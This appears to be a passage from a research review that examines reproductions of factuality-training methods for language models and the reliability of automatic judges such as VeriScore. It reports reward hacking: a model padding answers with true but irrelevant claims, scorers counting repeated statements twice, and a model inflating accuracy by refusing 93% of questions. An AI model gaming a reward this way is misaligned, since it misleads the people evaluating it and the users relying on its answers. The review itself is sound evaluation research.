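The patient might want the last row and the historian the first. Training with a fixed penalty for false claims fixes that choice in advance for every reader. A model that attaches reliable confidence to each claim could instead adjust each answer to its reader. It could give the patient only the claims above a high confidence cut-off, and give the historian all 30 claims with their probabilities.

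## Do the reported gains hold up when others test them?

Other researchers have rarely reproduced the published gains in full. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five training methods, and none fully matched its published results. They then trained the same model with each method, gave all five versions the same tests, and found no substantial gain in accuracy. But they trained some methods much less than the original teams had, so their results suggest that the gains are fragile, not necessarily that the methods don't work. The scores are also uncertain because a different evidence source or judge can change them more than the training did.

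### Five methods in their original set-ups

Amatya and colleagues tested FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO (GRPO with the VeriScore reward) and FAITH, a newer method for short questions. In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask a model each training question six times and sort the questions into four groups by whether any answer was right and whether all the answers meant the same thing. They then add a description of the question's group to the prompt. During PPO, a correct answer earns 1, plus an adjustment between −2 and +2 that depends on the group. After training, a second model revises the answers using Wikipedia passages.

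FAITH's bonus depends on the question, not the answer, so the policy can't learn from it which of two answers is better. The formula also gives no credit for declining to answer, so a guess never scores lower than a refusal.

The table compares the published results with the reproductions. Arrows run from the model before training to the model after training, except for FLAME, where they run from the standard pipeline to FLAME.

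| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, FActScore on biographies | 42.3% → 47.9% | 51.6% → 54.2% |
| FLAME, win rate over the standard pipeline | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama 3 model, F1@100 | 80.0% → 87.3% | 41.5% → 44.1% |
| FactAlign, Gemma 2B trained again, F1@100 | 61.7% → 86.5% | 42.8% → 40.1% |
| KnowRL, released model, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
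| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO, supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH, average gain in precision from PPO | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, FLAME again produced more accurate biographies than the standard pipeline of SFT and DPO, but its lead was 2.6 points instead of 5.6. Standard DPO again lowered accuracy, from 53.9% to 51.6%. The reproduction did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. After SFT, FLAME's model already had a lower win rate than the standard model (19.3% compared with 26.1%), whereas Lin and colleagues had reported a slightly higher win rate for FLAME. Lin and colleagues had not released their code or reward models, so Amatya and colleagues built substitutes. They also used a different GPT-4 judge, so they can't say which change lowered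 the win rate.

In the reproduction, the FactAlign model that Huang and Chen released beat the original Llama 3 by 2.7 points of F1@100 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2). Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0, so the model didn't improve by writing less. The published gain was 7.3 points, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the reproduction used a newer set of LongFact questions, which changed the scores of identical models by about 19 points.

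Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma 2B themselves but left out the general preference data, and its F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 4.5. Huang and Chen had also found that, without these data, Gemma did slightly worse than the SFT model, at 61.3% compared with 61.7%. The new run therefore supports Huang and Chen's finding that FactAlign needs the general data, but doesn't test the complete method.

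KnowRL's published gain reproduced, but the accuracy figure leaves out refused questions. The released model refused 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2% before training. Its 5.7% accuracy comes from 2 correct answers in 35 attempts, while the model had answered 9 questions correctly before training. Ren and colleagues regard more refusals on such questions as an improvement. They cite a rise in accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 29.3% to 34.0% as evidence that the model had not simply learned to refuse everything. Refusing is better than giving a wrong answer, but the rise in SimpleQA accuracy doesn't show that the model recalls more facts.

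KnowRL was also sensitive to its settings. The released code uses a learning rate ten times the paper's. With that rate, or without the initial SFT stage, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the training questions. With the paper's settings and the SFT stage, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

Amatya and colleagues reproduced very little of FactGRPO's large published gain. In their test, precision on AlpacaFact rose from 61.9% to 64.7%, compared with 60.2% to 79.7% in the original paper. They ran only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and had predicted a small gain.

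The short training run can't explain the whole difference, because the published gain from SFT also failed to replicate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that SFT alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%, half of their total gain. Amatya and colleagues used the SFT examples the original team had released, but precision in their common test rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. Before SFT, the model also scored about nine points higher than in the original paper, so the two tests probably differed in their prompts or grading.

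For FAITH, PPO raised precision on three of four sets of short questions and lowered it on the fourth. As one would expect from the reward formula, the model almost never refused to answer, although it had classed 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown. Amatya and colleagues left out the final revision with Wikipedia because they lacked the data for it.

The replication team wrote to all five original teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied when the replication team wrote its paper. The FAITH team supplied the missing data and confirmed that it had lost one of the configuration files.

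### The same model and the same tests

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used VeriScore to grade 490 biographies and 248 AlpacaFact answers, and GPT-4o to grade answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions. In the columns marked "relevant", a supported claim counts only if it also helps to answer the request. In the long-answer columns, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the untrained model after correction for multiple comparisons.

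| | Biographies: supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant | F1@20, relevant | AlpacaFact precision | TruthfulQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1%* | 23.7%* | 29.1%* | 58.2% | 40.3% |
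| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2%* | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2%* | 3.6%* | 10.1%* | 17.0% |

Only two of the long-answer scores are significantly better than the untrained model's. One is FAITH's precision on relevant claims, but its biographies averaged three words, against the untrained model's 274. The other is FactGRPO's F1@20 on relevant claims, which rose by 1.7 points. That gain is no longer significant if $K$ is 23 instead of 20. It may have come from SFT rather than GRPO, because the SFT model scored slightly higher than the full method before the relevance filter (39.4% and 38.3%).

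TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model's score is about ±3.4 points. The small changes for FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL could therefore be due to chance, but the losses of 18 points for FactGRPO and 25 for FAITH could not.

On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, FactGRPO raised the share of correct answers from 3.4% to 5.2%, mainly by attempting more questions. It declined to answer 41% of the 1,000, compared with 81% for the untrained model, and accuracy on attempted questions fell from 18.1% to 8.9%.

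### Does the reward matter more than the algorithm?

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the reward matters more than the choice between on-policy and offline training. FLAME and FactAlign use offline preference data, while the other three methods use on-policy reinforcement learning, and neither group clearly improved on the untrained model. Amatya and colleagues also compared the full methods with their SFT stages alone. Training after SFT changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. None of these changes was significant.

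These results show that neither kind of training had much effect, so they can't show whether the reward or the algorithm matters more. The largest losses also came before either kind of training began:

| | Untrained | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 16.5% | 17.0% |
| FactGRPO, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% |
| KnowRL, precision on biographies | 35.1% | 27.0% | 28.1% |

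The SFT examples explain these losses better than the rewards do. FAITH's examples are short answers to quiz questions, so the model learned to answer everything in a few words.

Amatya and colleagues tested the rewards directly by scoring each method's answers with the other methods' rewards. The untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's on FLAME's own reward. FactGRPO's answers scored highest on its own reward, but only because the other models didn't use the required format. The researchers conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factual accuracy.

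Too little training could produce the same pattern. FactGRPO's average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so its results are weak evidence of what stronger training on that reward would do.

Experiments that change one factor at a time better support the conclusion about rewards. In the KLCF experiments, for example, changing the reward affected FActScore much more than switching from DPO to GRPO did.

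### How fair was the common test?

The common test gave the methods less training than the original experiments did. Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters, which are extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained each method once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. Using a larger model or training all its weights might produce a gain that this test missed.

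The test was also a poor match for two of the methods. FLAME trains a model on its own answers to factual instructions, but in this test Llama 3.1 8B learned from Llama 2 70B's answers. FAITH's results on biographies are weak evidence against it, because Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers. Amatya and colleagues defend the test on the ground that Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method for factual accuracy.

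FactTune, the DPO method from the 2023 comparison, was not part of the test, and neither were DoLa, ITI or any other decoding method. When other teams reran FactTune and DoLa on biographies, the gains were small at best.

### Two factual rewards on four models

A second reproduction had more positive results. *Only Say What You Know* reports reruns of reinforcement learning with the VeriScore reward and with the binary reward, which gives a point to any answer the evidence doesn't contradict. The table gives average F1 over five sets of requests for long answers.

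| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6% | 59.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5% | 69.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 68.0% | 68.1% |

Both rewards raised Llama's score by more than six points, so such training may still help Llama 3.1 8B even though it didn't in the common test. On biographies, Llama's F1 rose from 48.2% to 55.0% with the VeriScore reward and to 55.7% with the binary one. For the Qwen models, neither reward changed the average by more than two points.

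The result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the original experiment on the same model. Chen, Asai and colleagues reported average claim counts for biographies which imply that the binary reward raised F1@26 from about 31% to 43%. In the rerun, F1 on biographies rose from 39.9% to 40.05%.

The reruns served as baselines for a rival method, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. The rival method uses VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 to rewrite the final answer using only the reliable steps. Llama scored 71.8% after SFT on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers, almost four points more than with either reward. The test also used VeriScore for scoring, so the new result needs independent reproduction as much as the older ones did.

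### True claims that don't answer the question

The reproduced FactGRPO model gave some answers much like the earlier one about Leon Wildes. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward because almost every claim was true.

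When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting claims labelled irrelevant as correct, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on AlpacaFact for every model that wrote long answers. The true drops may be smaller, because people who checked the relevance labels agreed with only 55% of the decisions to exclude a claim, compared with 99% of the decisions to keep one.

The researchers describe true but irrelevant claims as reward hacking. The reward encourages such claims, but this short training run had little effect on how often the model made them. The untrained model averaged 1.4 per biography and FactGRPO averaged 1.1. On AlpacaFact, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4.

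Repetition can also raise a score. In one biography, VeriScore counted twice the statement that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, because the second version had "an" in place of "a". In another, it counted song titles as supported claims. *Core* (2024) proposes a filter for informative claims, because a model could earn high precision by repeating itself or stating the obvious.

A biography can mislead readers even when every claim in it has support. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a text that describes two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer, as if they were one person. FActScore checks each claim separately and finds support for all of them, so the text scores 100%.

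Wording may also affect automatic scores for summaries. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reports signs that superficial cues influence the scores, and proposes testing this by adding "the document discusses" to every summary. The phrase doesn't make a summary more accurate, so any increase in the score would be an error.

### Changing the evidence, the target or the judge

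Scores for the same answers can vary by several points or more when researchers change the test. The table shows this for the untrained Llama model on the common test.

| Change to the test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia as evidence instead of web search, biographies | 35.1% | 14.0% |
| Only relevant claims count, biographies | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| Target $K$ of 29 instead of 5, F1 on biographies | 44.2% | 33.1% |
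| Open model gpt-oss-120b as judge instead of GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 46.6% |

Such changes matter because they affect some models more than others. FactGRPO's precision on biographies was slightly lower than the untrained model's when claims were checked with web search, but significantly higher when they were checked against Wikipedia. So the conclusion that training brought no significant gain in precision depends partly on the evidence source. Neither source is clearly right, since Wikipedia omits many true facts and web pages contain many false ones. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported.

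Changing $K$ or the judge altered the comparison less. FactGRPO had the highest F1 on biographies at every value of $K$ tested, and its large loss on TruthfulQA remained under both judges. Claim extraction also adds random variation. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) finds that models look about equally good at checking claims when they receive only the decisive passage, but differ more when they have to find the right source among full pages. A model that does well on the easier test may therefore be less reliable in a system like VeriScore, which gives the checker up to ten search results.

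### Do automatic judges agree with people?

To compare VeriScore with human judgment, two members of the reproduction team labelled 300 claims from the common test without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on whether web evidence supported a claim 78% of the time. VeriScore matched 84% of the labels on which both agreed. This figure may somewhat overstate VeriScore's agreement with human judgment, because it excludes the claims on which the two people disagreed.

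VeriScore's errors were mostly supported claims that it marked as unsupported. Where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If those rates applied to all the untrained model's claims about biographies, the evidence would support about 62% of them, while VeriScore counted 43% as supported. The 62% is a rough estimate because the sample contained equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The 35.1% in the earlier table is lower than 43% because it averages the precision of separate answers, and an answer with no claims counts as zero.

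Other automatic checkers also tend to leave claims undecided. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judging models the same evidence for 293 claims. Every judge left undecided some claims that the reference labels marked as supported or refuted. In 391 of 476 such cases, the judge itself returned no verdict, and the other 85 came from a later validation step. These may not all be errors, because the evidence may have been incomplete. But VeriScore treats undecided claims as unsupported, so a judge that leaves a true claim undecided lowers the measured precision of the model being tested.

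The choice of judge also matters in other tests. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of errors to answers and measured whether the scores fell. The scores tracked the errors much more closely with some judging models than with others. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), the best judges of research agents scored only 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on report quality. Claims that the sources did not support were among the hardest faults to detect.

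Some judges have done much better. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of labels and ranked four recent models in the same order as they did. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a judge that judged 92% of facts correctly in short answers and 94% in long ones. That judge was told to check whether an answer means the same as a correct one, which is easier than deciding whether search results support a claim.

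High average agreement also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between training methods, because the differences between methods are often small. A judge that is right 94% of the time could still produce a false gain of two points if it made more of its mistakes on one model's style of answer.
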